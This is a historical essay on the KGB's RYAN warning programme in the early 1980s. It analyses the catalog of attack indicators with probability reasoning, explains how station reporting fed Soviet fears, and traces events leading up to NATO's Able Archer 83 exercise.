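The catalog covers politics and government, the military, intelligence services, civil defense, and the economy. In each area, the KGB listed three levels of entries, from general to specific. A task is something officers should uncover, a measure is a step an attacker would take, and a special sign is something a person could observe. One political task was to uncover any decision to attack as it was being made. A measure under that task was an extraordinary meeting of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for decisions on defense. One special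 sign of such a meeting was a large number of official cars in the White House parking lot.

| Area | Tasks | Measures | Special signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 5 | 16 | 53 | 74 |
| Military | 3 | 10 | 60 | 73 |
| Intelligence services | 2 | 10 | 47 | 59 |
| Civil defense | 5 | 12 | 23 | 40 |
| Economic | 3 | 9 | 14 | 26 |
| All areas | 18 | 57 | 197 | 272 |

Historians usually put the number of indicators at 292, but the published English translation has the 272 entries counted in the table. In Schaefer and colleagues, Schaefer gives the figure of 292 for the 1984 or 1985 catalog, and Jones gives it for the catalog in May 1986. The KGB may have added entries between versions, or someone may have counted differently. The Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of the 292, though some only in part.

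Fewer than a third of the special signs concern military forces. The rest concern what officials, police, doctors, bankers and shipowners were doing, which an officer under diplomatic cover could see more easily than the inside of a missile base. The catalog also gives the least detail on some of the most important developments. One task was to notice the order to launch missiles, but the KGB listed no special signs for it and only repeated the order itself as a measure. It named higher readiness of the British and French nuclear forces as two more measures, again with no special signs.

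### Strong signs and weak ones

Several of the military signs are sound. The KGB told officers to look for nuclear weapons being moved from storage to the units that would use them, bombs and cruise missiles being loaded onto aircraft that did not normally stand on alert, and all Pershing and Lance missile batteries moving to their areas of operation. Officers were also to look for submarines being rushed out of port even if they were not ready for combat, and ships being towed to sea if they could not be repaired in time. These steps are expensive, disruptive and risky, so a government rarely takes them without a serious reason. Some of them would also be hard to avoid before a large war.

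Other entries among the KGB's "special indicators of immediate preparations" for a nuclear missile attack describe ordinary life in a capital. Officials turn down invitations to receptions, or several of them leave a dinner early. Ministers cut their vacations short. Former presidents arrive in Washington. The president meets the press less often. Museums close, farmers slaughter large numbers of livestock and store the meat, and a campaign urges people to give blood.

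The weak signs may also be worth almost nothing as evidence of a surprise attack, because a government counting on surprise would have a strong reason not to hold a national blood drive, empty its hospitals or close its largest museums in the week before it struck. Such measures fit a slow slide into war, when both sides expect fighting and prepare their populations.

The value of a sign depends on a comparison of two probabilities: how likely the sign is when an attack is coming, and how likely it is when none is. Statisticians call the first divided by the second the likelihood ratio. To update a belief, an analyst multiplies the earlier odds of an attack by this ratio:

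odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if an attack is coming ÷ chance of the sign if none is)

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the KGB would notice warheads leaving storage in 80 percent of the weeks before an attack and in 1 percent of ordinary weeks, a ratio of 80. Suppose also that the White House parking lot would be crowded in 90 percent of the weeks before an attack and in 30 percent of ordinary weeks. The ratio for the parking lot is only 3, even though it would be crowded before a larger share of attacks.

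If the chance of an attack was 1 in 10,000 to begin with, the crowded parking lot raises it to about 3 in 10,000, and the movement of warheads to about 1 in 126. That is still small, but it would justify an urgent effort to find out why the warheads had moved.

### Signs with no normal level

The parking-lot figure depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often a sign appears when nobody is preparing an attack. If the lot was also crowded in 90 percent of ordinary weeks, a crowded lot would not be evidence that an attack was being prepared. An officer therefore needed to know how common a sign normally was before he could interpret it.

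The catalog repeatedly listed "unusual", "unexpected" and "surprising" behavior as warning signs, along with more cars, guards or visits than normal, but it almost never defined normal. One of the few exceptions was the sign that NATO's situation room was sending out intelligence overviews more often than once every 24 hours. Another was the departure of two or three missile submarines from the American base at Holy Loch in Scotland. Residencies may have counted cars and lit windows themselves, but the catalog gave no figures to compare their counts with.

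The lack of base rates did more damage because the list was so long. If each of 292 signs had a 1 percent chance of appearing in a week when no attack was being prepared, and the signs were independent, the chance that none would appear is 0.99^292, or about 5 percent. At least one false alarm would therefore appear in about 95 percent of such weeks.

The watchers would see an average of 2.9 false signs a week, or roughly 150 a year. They would see three or more in over half of all weeks, and none in only about three weeks a year. Watching only the 226 signs that the Stasi said it could cover would hardly help, because at least one false sign would still appear in about 90 percent of weeks. If each sign's weekly chance of a false alarm were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, at least one false sign from the full list would appear in about 25 percent of weeks.

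A rate of 1 percent is too low for many entries on the real list. In a year an officer could expect far more than one week in which several senior officials canceled appointments or an agency worked late. The calculation also ignores that the real signs tended to appear together. This would leave more weeks with no alarm, but in the other weeks several alarms would tend to come at once and look much more convincing.

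### No signs of peace

None of the 272 entries in the published translation describes an event that would make an attack less likely. The KGB could have asked its officers to report when Pershing batteries were in their garrisons, when submarines were in port for scheduled repairs, or when the president's family was at home. The catalog had no place to record such things, so an officer could only report a warning sign or fail to find one.

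This omission breaks a basic rule of evidence. If seeing a sign makes an attack more likely, then looking properly and not seeing it must make an attack less likely. The reason is that the original probability is an average over the two possible results:

P(attack) = P(attack | sign) × P(sign) + P(attack | no sign) × P(no sign)

If seeing a sign raises the probability of an attack, not seeing it must lower that probability. In the invented example about warheads, watchers miss the movement before 20 percent of attacks and correctly see nothing in 99 percent of ordinary weeks. A week in which they see nothing therefore cuts the odds of an attack to about a fifth, from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 50,000. The absence of a strong sign is useful evidence, and the KGB would have had a lot of this evidence in a normal week.

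Some entries come close to treating opposite events as signs of the same thing. Under the same measure of preparation, the KGB listed both large exercises by American strategic forces and the cancellation of scheduled exercises at missile training sites. It listed faster completion of maintenance at missile launch sites, but also the end of routine maintenance there. Heavier traffic on some military communication networks was a sign, and so was an order to restrict traffic. Each entry can be defended separately. For example, commanders preparing for war might well clear ordinary messages off a network to make room for urgent ones. But with all these entries on the list, an anxious analyst could count almost any change in routine as a warning.

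Innocent explanations did not necessarily reduce suspicion. The KGB wrote in one entry that museums might close under the pretext of repairs, and in another it described troops kept in garrisons or training areas on the pretext of an exercise. An officer who found builders at work in a closed museum had therefore found what the entry predicted. An attacker might indeed lie, but real and pretended repairs look the same from the street, and real ones are far more common.

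In two entries, the KGB excluded a known harmless cause. It counted unusual activity in NATO's military staffs as a sign only if it was unconnected with the alliance's large command exercises, and it made the same exception for frequent intelligence overviews. These exceptions were simple, and the KGB could have used such exceptions much more widely.

### One exercise, many signs

The fault with the largest effect on the numbers was that many signs had the same causes. If the United States raised the alert level at its bases in West Germany, an observer might see more guards, canceled leave, protective masks for the troops, full fuel tanks and ammunition ready for distribution. The KGB divided these observations among four signs. It also listed all four twice, once for American installations abroad and once for the armies of NATO countries, so eight entries could describe one decision.

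The list also repeated subjects across areas. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the American government's response to disasters, appears under both politics and civil defense. A busy week at FEMA would have produced matching signs in both areas, and a reader in Moscow could easily have taken one as confirmation of the other.

A large exercise could produce signs in nearly every area at once. Jones, in his essay for Schaefer and colleagues, notes that several signs in the catalog appeared during NATO's exercises in the autumn of 1983, including troop transfers by large transport aircraft and changes in communications. The National Security Archive has found that those exercises also matched signs Soviet intelligence had defined for Britain.

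To calculate the size of the resulting error, assume again that the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, and that ten signs appear, each three times as likely if an attack is coming as if one is not. If the signs are independent, the analyst multiplies the odds by 3 ten times, or by 59,049 in total. The odds go from 9,999 to 1 against an attack to about 5.9 to 1 in favor, a probability of about 86 percent.

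If all ten signs come from one exercise, they give an analyst who knows about the exercise no further evidence of an attack, because the exercise would produce them whether or not it concealed one. The analyst's only evidence is then the exercise itself. If NATO holds large exercises in one week out of three, and would certainly use one to hide an attack, then an exercise is three times as likely in a week of attack as in an ordinary week. Learning of the exercise therefore triples the odds of an attack, and the probability becomes about 3 in 10,000.

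| Independent causes behind the ten signs | Factor by which the odds rise | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 5 | 243 | 2.4% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 40% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 86% |

Every row has the same ten reports, collected with the same care. The results differ only because each row reflects a different judgment about why the signs appeared together. The example also favors the KGB's fear of disguised attacks by assuming that every attack would begin under cover of an exercise. Even so, exercises are weak evidence of an attack, because NATO held so many of them without attacking anyone.

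Here too, the absence of strong signs would count against an attack. If the analyst wrongly treated the ten signs as independent but noted that no warheads had left storage, the probability would fall from 86 percent to about 54 percent. If a second, independent sign of the same quality were also absent, the probability would fall below 20 percent.

The initial estimate also matters. An analyst who already put the chance of an attack at 10 percent would raise it to 25 percent after learning of a single exercise. Andropov's 1981 order encouraged a high initial estimate because it was worded as if the preparations existed.

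The KGB could recognize when several warning signs had the same cause. In its monthly report for February 1987, the KGB (1987) noted more activity by the top military commands of the United States and NATO, and attributed most of it to preparations for one exercise, Wintex/Cimex 87. The exercise, due in March, would practice a global nuclear war with government institutions taking part, and could have matched many entries in the catalog. The analysts instead saw the greatest danger of armed conflict in the eastern Mediterranean and Central America. However, relations with Washington were much better by then, so the report does not show that analysts would have been equally calm in 1983.

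### Signs that Soviet conduct could produce

In the catalog's section on intelligence services, the KGB treated almost any Western action against Soviet spies as a possible preparation for war. It listed expulsions of Soviet staff, visa refusals, new travel limits, closer surveillance of Soviet employees, and attempts to recruit them. It also included a general worsening of working conditions for Soviet intelligence officers abroad. The reasoning is understandable, since a government planning an attack would want to cut off the other side's intelligence first.

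Governments also expel spies because they have caught them. During 1983, every NATO member except Luxembourg took action against Soviet agents, including expulsions and detentions, according to Polgar's *The KGB*. A KGB analyst could interpret these actions as a coordinated effort to shut down Soviet intelligence before a war. A simpler explanation is that the KGB was running many operations and some had gone wrong.

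RYAN itself made that outcome more likely. The February 1983 directive told residencies to use all their operational staff, find new agents and watch guarded buildings. Fischer finds that the KGB gave up its usual caution and proper tradecraft to collect these warnings. Officers who took more risks were more likely to be caught, and their expulsion then counted as a sign of the attack they had been looking for. Western security services could produce other signs in the same way, for instance by posting more guards at a base after noticing Soviet visitors, or by refusing to let diplomats travel near it.

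One entry is even more directly circular. The KGB treated Western efforts to discover what Moscow knew about American plans for a nuclear strike as a sign of attack. Britain was learning this from Gordievsky, who had given it the directive. It wanted the information to understand why the Soviet Union was so frightened. If the KGB had discovered the operation, it could have counted British spying as evidence that the fear was justified.

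Soviet actions could also change what Western politicians said in public. The catalog listed among its warning signs an increase in anti-Soviet propaganda and statements in the media that Soviet policy had become more aggressive and required countermeasures. Such statements were bound to multiply after a Soviet fighter shot down KAL 007 in September 1983, killing 269 people. Reagan called the shootdown "an act of barbarism". An analyst who left the shootdown out of a report could easily mistake the reaction to it for a campaign to prepare the public for war.

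To correct this fault, analysts would have had to discuss Soviet behavior as a cause of what they observed. The catalog has no place for that, because its entries cover what the adversary does and include almost nothing about what the Soviet Union might have done beforehand.

### What can be said for the list

In August 1984, KGB and Stasi officers spent five days discussing the indicators. The KGB wanted "objective" signs that would be hard to manipulate, according to a summary by the Wilson Center Digital Archive. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf 1984) records a remark that the signs needed to be more precise and a warning about "the problem of not getting deceived". Jones thinks the officers were worried that false warnings could lead Soviet forces to strike first, but the phrase could equally refer to NATO hiding a real attack. Signs that are hard to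 fake would help with either kind of deception, but they would not prevent a false alarm based on ten true reports that all came from one exercise.

The length of the list has a reasonable explanation. In the same talks, the Soviet side said that it could not know in advance how the enemy would choose to start a war. A short list built around one scenario might miss the others. The KGB also wanted to refine its indicators by studying how Western governments had behaved in past crises, a sensible method that could have produced some of the missing base rates.

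Jones argues that the full catalog makes RYAN look more rational and effective than the short list published by Gordievsky. He notes, for example, that RYAN's watchers had identified two presidential aircraft with electronics designed to keep working in a nuclear war. The aircraft were part of secret American arrangements for continuing the government after an attack, so their movements would have been well worth watching. Schaefer is less impressed and thinks many of the Stasi's documents on RYAN read like bureaucratic exercises, aiming for a completeness on paper that nobody could achieve in practice. The catalog supports both judgments, since it lists good military signs but gives very little guidance on how to weigh them against the rest.

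Weak signs can help to time an event that strong evidence has already made probable. Jones mentions US Army training material suggesting that an observer might have predicted the start of the American air war against Iraq in January 1991 from the number of pizzas delivered to the Pentagon. Pizza deliveries are no better a sign than cars at the White House, but by then half a million American troops were in the Gulf and a United Nations deadline had just passed, so war was already likely and the main uncertainty was the date. The KGB, however, was using weak signs to detect an attack when it had no strong evidence that anyone intended one.

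Both sides routinely kept lists of this kind, and a government facing thousands of nuclear weapons would have been negligent not to look for signs of their use. American and British intelligence had been compiling indicators of a Soviet attack since the late 1940s, and in 1954 the United States set up a National Indications Center to monitor them. The Soviet Union had asked its embassies in capitalist countries for similar reports during the Berlin crisis of 1961.

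The closest known American counterpart to the KGB's catalog was the Warsaw Pact Early Warning Indicator Project. Jones found it in a CIA memorandum of February 1, 1985, from the national intelligence officer for warning to the head of Soviet analysis. The CIA was working with the Defense Intelligence Agency, and presumably with allied services, on a list of indicators for its station chiefs abroad to monitor. The list covered the Warsaw Pact's defense industry, among other subjects, and the project was meant to increase cooperation among intelligence services on early warning. In these respects it closely resembled KGB and Stasi work in the same months.

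Censors removed most of the memorandum, so nobody outside the government can check whether the American list had base rates, signs of peace or warnings about common causes. It may have had some of the same faults. But American analysts had an advantage in using it, because they counted the absence of a strong sign as evidence, which KGB officers had no way to do with their catalog. Fischer reports that in their May 1984 estimate, the analysts argued that Soviet leaders probably did not think war was imminent because Soviet forces as a whole had not gone to combat readiness.

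## How KGB stations reported, and why the reports fed the fear

KGB headquarters relied on what its officers abroad chose to report to judge the danger of an American attack. In March 1982 it sent the senior officer who coordinated the RYAN requirements to Washington to oversee collection. The results went into daily briefing books for the Politburo, according to Shvets, who served in the Washington residency and is cited in Fischer's monograph for the CIA (1997).

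Gordievsky described a "vicious circle" in which officers sent reports they did not believe, and those reports led headquarters to ask for more. Soviet and East German documents support some steps in this process well, but others still rest mainly on his word.

### Gordievsky in London

Gordievsky began working for British intelligence in 1974, during a KGB posting in Denmark. He came to London in June 1982 as deputy head of the residency, and the KGB appointed him to head it early in 1985. Soon afterward, acting on information from Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, the KGB called him home on a pretext and interrogated him. In late July he used a prearranged signal to start a British plan for his escape.

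A KGB expert on NATO briefed him on RYAN in Moscow before he reached London. The expert spoke dutifully of the need for well-placed agents, but emphasized what officers could see for themselves, such as lights burning late in government offices. In the CIA monograph, Fischer takes this as a sign that the KGB had become largely unable to recruit good agents. Its officers had to rely on sources open to anyone in London, including newspapers and the radio.

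While in London, Gordievsky secretly copied many of the instructions that headquarters sent abroad, and he and Andrew later published them in translation. According to the Stratford Herald, he met his British handler in a safe flat in Bayswater, near the embassy. Sir Christopher Curwen, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, summarized Gordievsky's intelligence for Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher in *Director-General Secret Intelligence Service letter to MT*.

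MI6 told the CIA that the RYAN material came from a middle-ranking official who was not in London, according to the book extract on CrimeReads. This protected Gordievsky, but Fischer wrote in the CIA's classified journal that it left American analysts with fragments from a source whose reliability they could not establish for themselves. Readers in Moscow would have a similar problem with their own service's reports.

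Gordievsky's record was good but not perfect. His information helped Britain expel 31 KGB officers after his escape. But in 1984 he told the British about a supposed spy at a listening post on Cyprus, and the authorities held eight servicemen for a year before the case collapsed. He later withdrew a claim that Harry Hopkins, President Franklin Roosevelt's adviser, had been a Soviet agent. Both mistakes were accusations against people and did not involve the documents he had copied. Two other former KGB officers, Shvets and Oleg Kalugin, later confirmed that the alert existed. Fischer still considers Gordievsky's account of RYAN accurate, but in his essay for Schaefer and colleagues he admits that he and other commentators had been "mesmerized" by the stark tone of the cables and of Gordievsky's accounts.

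### From a London newspaper to Moscow

Under the directive of February 1983, officers had to find Britain's blood donor centers, learn how much they paid for blood, and report at once if the price rose unexpectedly. But British donors gave their blood for free. According to CrimeReads, nobody in the KGB's stations dared to point out the mistake. This mistake could not cause a false alarm, because there was no price to rise, but it shows that officers would let a factual error stand even when they could have corrected it without questioning the threat.

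In March 1984 headquarters praised the London residency for a story about blood donors. Blood services need donors in peacetime too, so such a story is very weak evidence of war. The praise probably did more harm than the story, because it showed officers what kind of report Moscow wanted.

Two other London messages had equally ordinary origins. The residency sent Moscow a press story about the American cruise missiles at Greenham Common, an air base west of London, as a top-priority cable, and a BBC broadcast prompted another message. Both reports were public, but a top-priority cable from a residency looked like urgent secret intelligence. Since Gordievsky was for a long time the West's only source on RYAN, all three cases are best treated as part of his testimony.

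In Moscow, such a report could lose the details that would have helped a reader judge it. According to Wolf's note on the talks of August 1984, the KGB planned for evaluation units to assess raw reports, "neutralize" them so that nobody could identify the source, and forward them to the RYAN division. Intelligence services hide sources to protect agents, but a reader who cannot tell whether a report came from a spy in a defense ministry or from a newspaper cannot know how much weight to give it. The KGB was still building this system, so the note does not prove that analysts removed the source from the Greenham Common story, though the need to protect agents was just as great before 1984.

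Removing the source also made repetition hard to detect. The KGB, the GRU and the Czechoslovak service all had officers in London who could read the same article. If each sent it to Moscow without naming the newspaper, one journalist's work could look like three independent warnings.

In September 1983 Kryuchkov told Mielke that Andropov, though officially on vacation, spent half of each day reading information, including reports from the KGB and the Stasi. Late that year Georgi Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, showed his adviser Sergei Tarasenko a top-secret KGB paper. Tarasenko recalled in 1993 that, according to the paper, the United States had prepared everything for a first strike and might attack Soviet command centers. Kornienko asked how to counter the threat politically, and Tarasenko's group suggested leaking word that Moscow knew of the American plans and did not fear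 them. Tarasenko's recollection, which Fischer quotes in the CIA monograph, is good evidence that the KGB was alarming other parts of the government, but it does not show whether the paper drew on reports from the residencies.

| Step in the circle | Best evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters asked for signs of an attack | Andropov's speeches, the February 1983 directive, the East German files | Strong |
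| Officers in the field doubted the threat | Gordievsky and Shvets | Fair, but both wrote after leaving the KGB |
| Officers sent alarming reports that they did not believe | Gordievsky | One witness |
| Analysts removed details of the source | Wolf's note of August 1984 | Strong as evidence of a plan, weaker for 1983 |
| Soviet leaders received the results | Shvets on the briefing books, Kryuchkov on Andropov's reading | Fair |
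| The reports made headquarters more afraid | Gordievsky | One witness, who was in London |

The last row matters most for the argument that RYAN made war more likely, and it has some of the weakest support. Headquarters made its demands more urgent in February 1983, but it gave the upcoming deployment of Pershing II missiles as a reason. It might have done the same if every residency had reported nothing alarming.

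### Reporting every two weeks

The February 1983 directive required residencies to report at least once every two weeks, even if they had found nothing, on the government bodies and counterintelligence services that would take part in a nuclear war. The rule seems to have covered only part of the work, since Kryuchkov told Wolf that October that headquarters had given "a few assignments" of this kind to some of its officers. By August 1984 the KGB wanted monthly reports from selected officers under diplomatic cover, and immediate reports of anything urgent. Yet residencies were still reporting every two weeks in November 1991, when the chief of foreign intelligence ended RYAN and complained of the "huge material and human resources" it consumed.

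The rule was sensible because when an officer sends nothing, headquarters cannot tell whether he looked and found no signs or did not look at all. A regular report removes this doubt, so the rule could have given Moscow the evidence of peace that the KGB's catalog of indicators had no place for.

Vadim Bakatin, the last chairman of the KGB, called RYAN "a sort of window dressing" that amounted to regular reports that some country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days. If most reports were like this, the circle Gordievsky described applies to only a minority of them. But Bakatin took over the KGB in August 1991, and he may have been describing a routine that had lost its urgency years earlier.

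Even honest reports that officers had found no signs of an attack could not reassure Moscow for long. An officer counting lit windows was unlikely to detect a secret decision in Washington, so headquarters learned very little when he found no sign of one. A government that had not decided on war one week could also do so the next. And headquarters had told its officers to expect an attack prepared in great secrecy, so a quiet fortnight looked like something an attacker would try to produce.

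The deadline also gave officers a reason to find something. Suppose an officer who wants to avoid sending an empty report can find a suitable press story in 95 percent of ordinary fortnights and in every fortnight before an attack (all figures here are invented). His report is then only 1.05 times as likely if an attack is coming as if none is, so it should barely change anyone's mind. But a reader in Moscow may assume that the officer reports only what worries him. That reader might expect such a report in 5 percent of ordinary fortnights and 50 percent of those before an attack, and so think it ten times as likely if an attack is coming.

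If the reader starts by putting the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, two such reports raise his estimate to about 1 in 100. With the correct ratio, his estimate would stay close to 1 in 10,000. The reports may be accurate in every detail, but the reader goes wrong because he does not know why the officer sent them.

### The Czechoslovak and East German services

Moscow also gave the work to its allies. The head of the Czechoslovak station in London told Gordievsky that his service had never had to collect military intelligence before RYAN. Two former East German officers recalled that the Warsaw Pact had left warning of war to its military intelligence services until the early 1980s. Many of the people looking for signs of a nuclear attack were new to the task.

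According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Washington knew about the orders to the KGB and Czechoslovak stations by 1984 at the latest. The CIA also had its own source, a Czechoslovak intelligence officer who worked closely with the KGB on RYAN. According to Jones, this officer partly corroborated Gordievsky and said that his KGB counterparts had an almost visceral obsession with the parallel between 1941 and 1983. His account is valuable because it did not come through London, and it suggests that some of the KGB officers who worked on RYAN believed in the threat.

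East Germany had far more to offer. German counterintelligence officials think that Wolf's service, the HVA, may have supplied up to 80 percent of all Warsaw Pact intelligence on NATO. It told agents in West German ministries and defense firms to report new information on weapons research at once, without waiting for their next meeting with a courier. It also found out how the Americans were transporting, assembling and stationing the Pershing II and cruise missiles, but failed to get the most sensitive technical data. Between 1983 and 1989, East German intelligence tried to recruit at least 1,500 West German officers and sergeants, and asked many of them about mobilization plans or alert procedures.

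The East Germans called their version of RYAN KWA, short for the German word for a nuclear attack. They planned a situation center with a direct link to the KGB, safe houses for agents in West Germany, and yearly drills in which HVA officers practiced for a surprise attack. Fischer finds that the HVA needed more than a year after Mielke's order of February 1985 to organize the center, and by then Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy.

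Better sources did not necessarily make the assessment calmer. The KGB and the HVA knew NATO's alert procedures in detail from their agents in its headquarters. NATO had designed the procedures to give warning of a Warsaw Pact attack in time to organize a defense. Fischer writes in his essay for Schaefer and colleagues that this did not reassure the two services, which declared that NATO's "crisis management" could serve an attack as well as a defense. That was true, but it meant that even secret documents about NATO's defensive plans could not count against the theory that the West was preparing a first strike.

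Moscow paid less attention to its ally's own worries. Mielke repeatedly argued that war could also begin in other ways, such as a crisis in Central Europe, and he raised the point again with the KGB's visiting experts in August 1984. Shapkin, who led the Soviet delegation, had said that the KGB would look at other possibilities after it had dealt with the most dangerous one.

### A larger staff

By the summer of 1984 the KGB had turned RYAN into a permanent bureaucracy. It had set aside 300 posts for the work, 50 of them in the new division at foreign intelligence headquarters, according to Wolf's note. Fischer places all 300 in the division, with 50 of them filled, but the wording of the note better supports a division of 50 posts.

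The KGB planned four sections for the division. One would watch the indicators around the clock, with two people on each 24-hour shift and about 15 posts in all, a number the KGB expected to grow. Another would study the indicators and keep the list up to date, a third would follow political and military developments, and a fourth would coordinate the work. The division's head would also serve as secretary of a special RYAN commission under Chebrikov, the KGB chairman, which gave him direct access to the KGB's leadership. The posts were hard to fill because the KGB had few officers with experience in warning intelligence.

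An article on Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog, suggests that the KGB may have created the division in response to its own false warnings during Able Archer. The timing fits, but the note does not mention the exercise. Some of the plans look like attempts to fix the reporting system. The section that followed political and military developments was to constantly assess whether they "actually constitute a crisis or not", which a list of signs could not show.

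The KGB also decided to give its operational units tasks derived from the list of indicators rather than the full list, partly for secrecy and partly to avoid "boilerplate language". Headquarters was apparently worried that officers who had the list would repeat its wording in their reports. In the published documents, this is the closest Moscow comes to confirming Gordievsky's complaint. The decision also made it harder for officers to warn headquarters that a sign was meaningless, because they did not know which signs it was counting.

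### What Wolf wrote, and when

The disputed remarks about revising the RYAN indicators and not being deceived come from Wolf's 1984 summary of what Shapkin told the East Germans. The National Security Archive attributes them to Wolf himself, and historians often cite him as a senior skeptic who put his doubts about RYAN on paper that year. The call for "clear-headedness" is also from his summary of Shapkin's remarks, and it concerned training staff for the new division. Shapkin also gave the warning that computer projects could fail, which some historians credit to Wolf. The line about whether developments amount to a crisis describes the duties of a KGB section.

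In his 1997 memoir, Wolf wrote that his Soviet partners had become "obsessed" with the danger of a nuclear missile attack, and that he found their war games "a burdensome waste of time". He also recalled a conversation in February 1980 in which Andropov, more somber than Wolf had ever seen him, described nuclear war as a real threat.

In August 1984 Wolf's service said it fully agreed with the KGB's proposals. It promised to revise its own catalog to conform strictly to the Soviet one and to set up a working group on the KGB's model. If Wolf already thought the work was pointless, he hid this from Moscow. He may also have become more skeptical later, after the attack had not come and East Germany had ceased to exist.

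### Why doubts stayed in the field

Guk, the head of the London residency, considered headquarters' demands "ridiculous" and made only a show of complying, according to CrimeReads. Wolf said he obeyed because these orders, like any others, were not open to discussion. A station chief who objected would have been telling Kryuchkov that a program launched by Andropov, the country's leader from November 1982, was a mistake, while an officer who sent a press clipping risked nothing.

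In any case, the reporting system gave officers little opportunity to object. According to the summary in Wolf's note, the 1984 instructions contained about five pages explaining the problem, one or two tasks in each of five areas, and rules on when to report. The summary mentions no request for an officer's own opinion on whether an attack was likely. Officers sent their observations directly to the head of foreign intelligence, with a copy to the unit that supervised them. Headquarters alone assessed whether an attack was likely, although its officers in London and Washington knew those countries much better.

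Secrecy also left the diplomats who dealt with American officials every week little chance to challenge the KGB's reports. Headquarters marked the 1983 directive "strictly personal" for each station chief. Even Dobrynin received no official word of RYAN and learned of it from the head of the KGB residency in his own embassy. Kornienko showed Tarasenko the KGB's paper on an American first strike, but told him to forget he had seen it.

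The disbelief may also have been less widespread than the memoirs suggest. Gordievsky, Shvets and Wolf all published their accounts after leaving their services, when nobody had a reason to admit having believed an attack was coming. By contrast, the CIA's Czechoslovak source described officers gripped by the memory of 1941. Most residencies probably had a mixture of believers, skeptics and people who did not think much about it, and the reporting rules would have led all of them to send similar cables.

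The armed forces had their own sources and were freer to discount what the KGB told them. Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, told an American interviewer after the Cold War that the KGB may have "overstated the level of tension" because its officers were generally incompetent in military affairs. The two services were rivals, so his criticism calls for some caution. Still, it suggests that the officers who controlled the missiles did not automatically share the KGB's alarm.

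## Autumn 1983: what Soviet forces did during Able Archer, and how close war came

NATO held the Able Archer 83 exercise in the second week of November 1983. This is the week for which it matters most how far Soviet commanders shared the KGB's alarm. Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed aircraft and stopped their routine flights. Historians accept that Soviet forces took unusual steps that week, but they disagree about what Soviet leaders believed, and so about how close the two sides came to war.

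### Three incidents before the exercise

In April and May 1983, three American carrier groups with 40 ships practiced all-out war against Soviet forces in the Pacific. Navy aircraft flew a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on Zeleny, a small island near the southern end of the Kuril chain. Joint Chiefs staff acknowledged that the planes had "probably" crossed the islands, but the State Department rejected Moscow's protest because the United States did not recognize the territory as Soviet. According to a declassified National Security Agency history, such naval operations were "calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". Andropov responded by ordering Soviet forces to shoot at any aircraft that crossed the border again, according to the National Security Archive.

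The Soviet ground controllers who tracked KAL 007 on September 1 thought it was an American reconnaissance plane, and one had been flying a parallel route nearby to observe a missile test. Kryuchkov told Mielke later that month that the Soviets would not have fired if they had known the plane carried passengers. The controllers had interpreted an ambiguous radar track in the most dangerous way, and the flights over the Kurils had made that interpretation more believable. Miles finds that former officials writing in Russian memoirs remember this incident as the most dangerous of the decade and do not mention Able Archer.

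On September 26 the new Soviet warning satellites, Oko, signaled a mass launch of American land-based missiles. Soviet leaders would have had at most 25 minutes before the warheads landed. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided at once that the alarm was false, and the General Staff accepted his judgment. RYAN was separate from the satellite system and played no part in the incident.

Miles treats Petrov's decision as evidence that Soviet commanders were not expecting an attack, since frightened commanders should have challenged it. This argument has some force, but the commanders may have distrusted a warning system that was only a year old. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's work, suggests that the false alarm may reveal more about nuclear stability than Able Archer does. That seems right, because Petrov had a direct report of an attack under way, whereas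 the people watching Able Archer knew that NATO had scheduled an exercise.

By November relations were even worse. American troops had invaded Grenada in late October. Andropov had not appeared in public since August 18, and his kidneys had failed in September. He was too ill to attend the celebration of the Bolshevik Revolution on November 7. In a Kremlin speech at about that time, Politburo member Grigory Romanov called the international situation "white hot, thoroughly white hot".

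### What NATO rehearsed

Every autumn NATO held a series of exercises called Autumn Forge. In 1983 the series included Reforger, which brought thousands of American troops to Europe, and more than twenty other exercises on land, at sea and in the air. The last was Able Archer, a command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchange messages and make decisions while most troops stay where they are.

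The planners based their scenario on the real tensions of the time. In it, the Soviet Union fought proxy wars in Iran, Syria and Yemen, then invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. On November 4 its army crossed into West Germany and used chemical weapons. NATO responded with chemical weapons and then with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe. When these failed to stop the advance, NATO launched an all-out attack. The planners called NATO "Blue" and its enemy "Orange", and Jones used one of their lines, "Blue's use of nuclear weapons did not stop Orange's aggression," as the title of a collection of exercise records.

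Warsaw Pact intelligence had watched NATO run the exercise in earlier years. In 1983 NATO used substantially different procedures and message formats for moving from conventional to nuclear war, and headquarters sent more messages to the units below them. Earlier exercises had begun with NATO forces already at General Alert, the highest stage. In 1983, messages sent before the exercise moved the forces, on paper, from normal readiness through each stage up to General Alert, so an eavesdropper would have heard something closer to the approach of a real war.

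It is less clear whether American missile units moved during the exercise. In *War Scare* (Jones and Barrass, 2017), an exchange of letters in *Survival*, Jones argues that American troops took missiles and launchers to dispersal sites in the woods around Ulm, Schwäbisch Gmünd and Heilbronn. He also notes that more than 50 NATO officers had taken a course in the new release procedures in October. Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, replies that nobody has dated these movements to the days of the exercise, and that NATO trained its nuclear units all year. He adds that the missiles were Pershing 1As, whose range of about 740 kilometers was too short to reach the Soviet Union from West Germany.

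The most senior Western leaders took no part in Able Archer. According to Miles, the National Security Council kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. His source is an October 1989 interview with Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser. But McFarlane told the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that he could not remember hearing anything about Able Archer while he was at the council. The leaders' absence is well established, but the evidence that someone arranged it to calm Moscow is weak.

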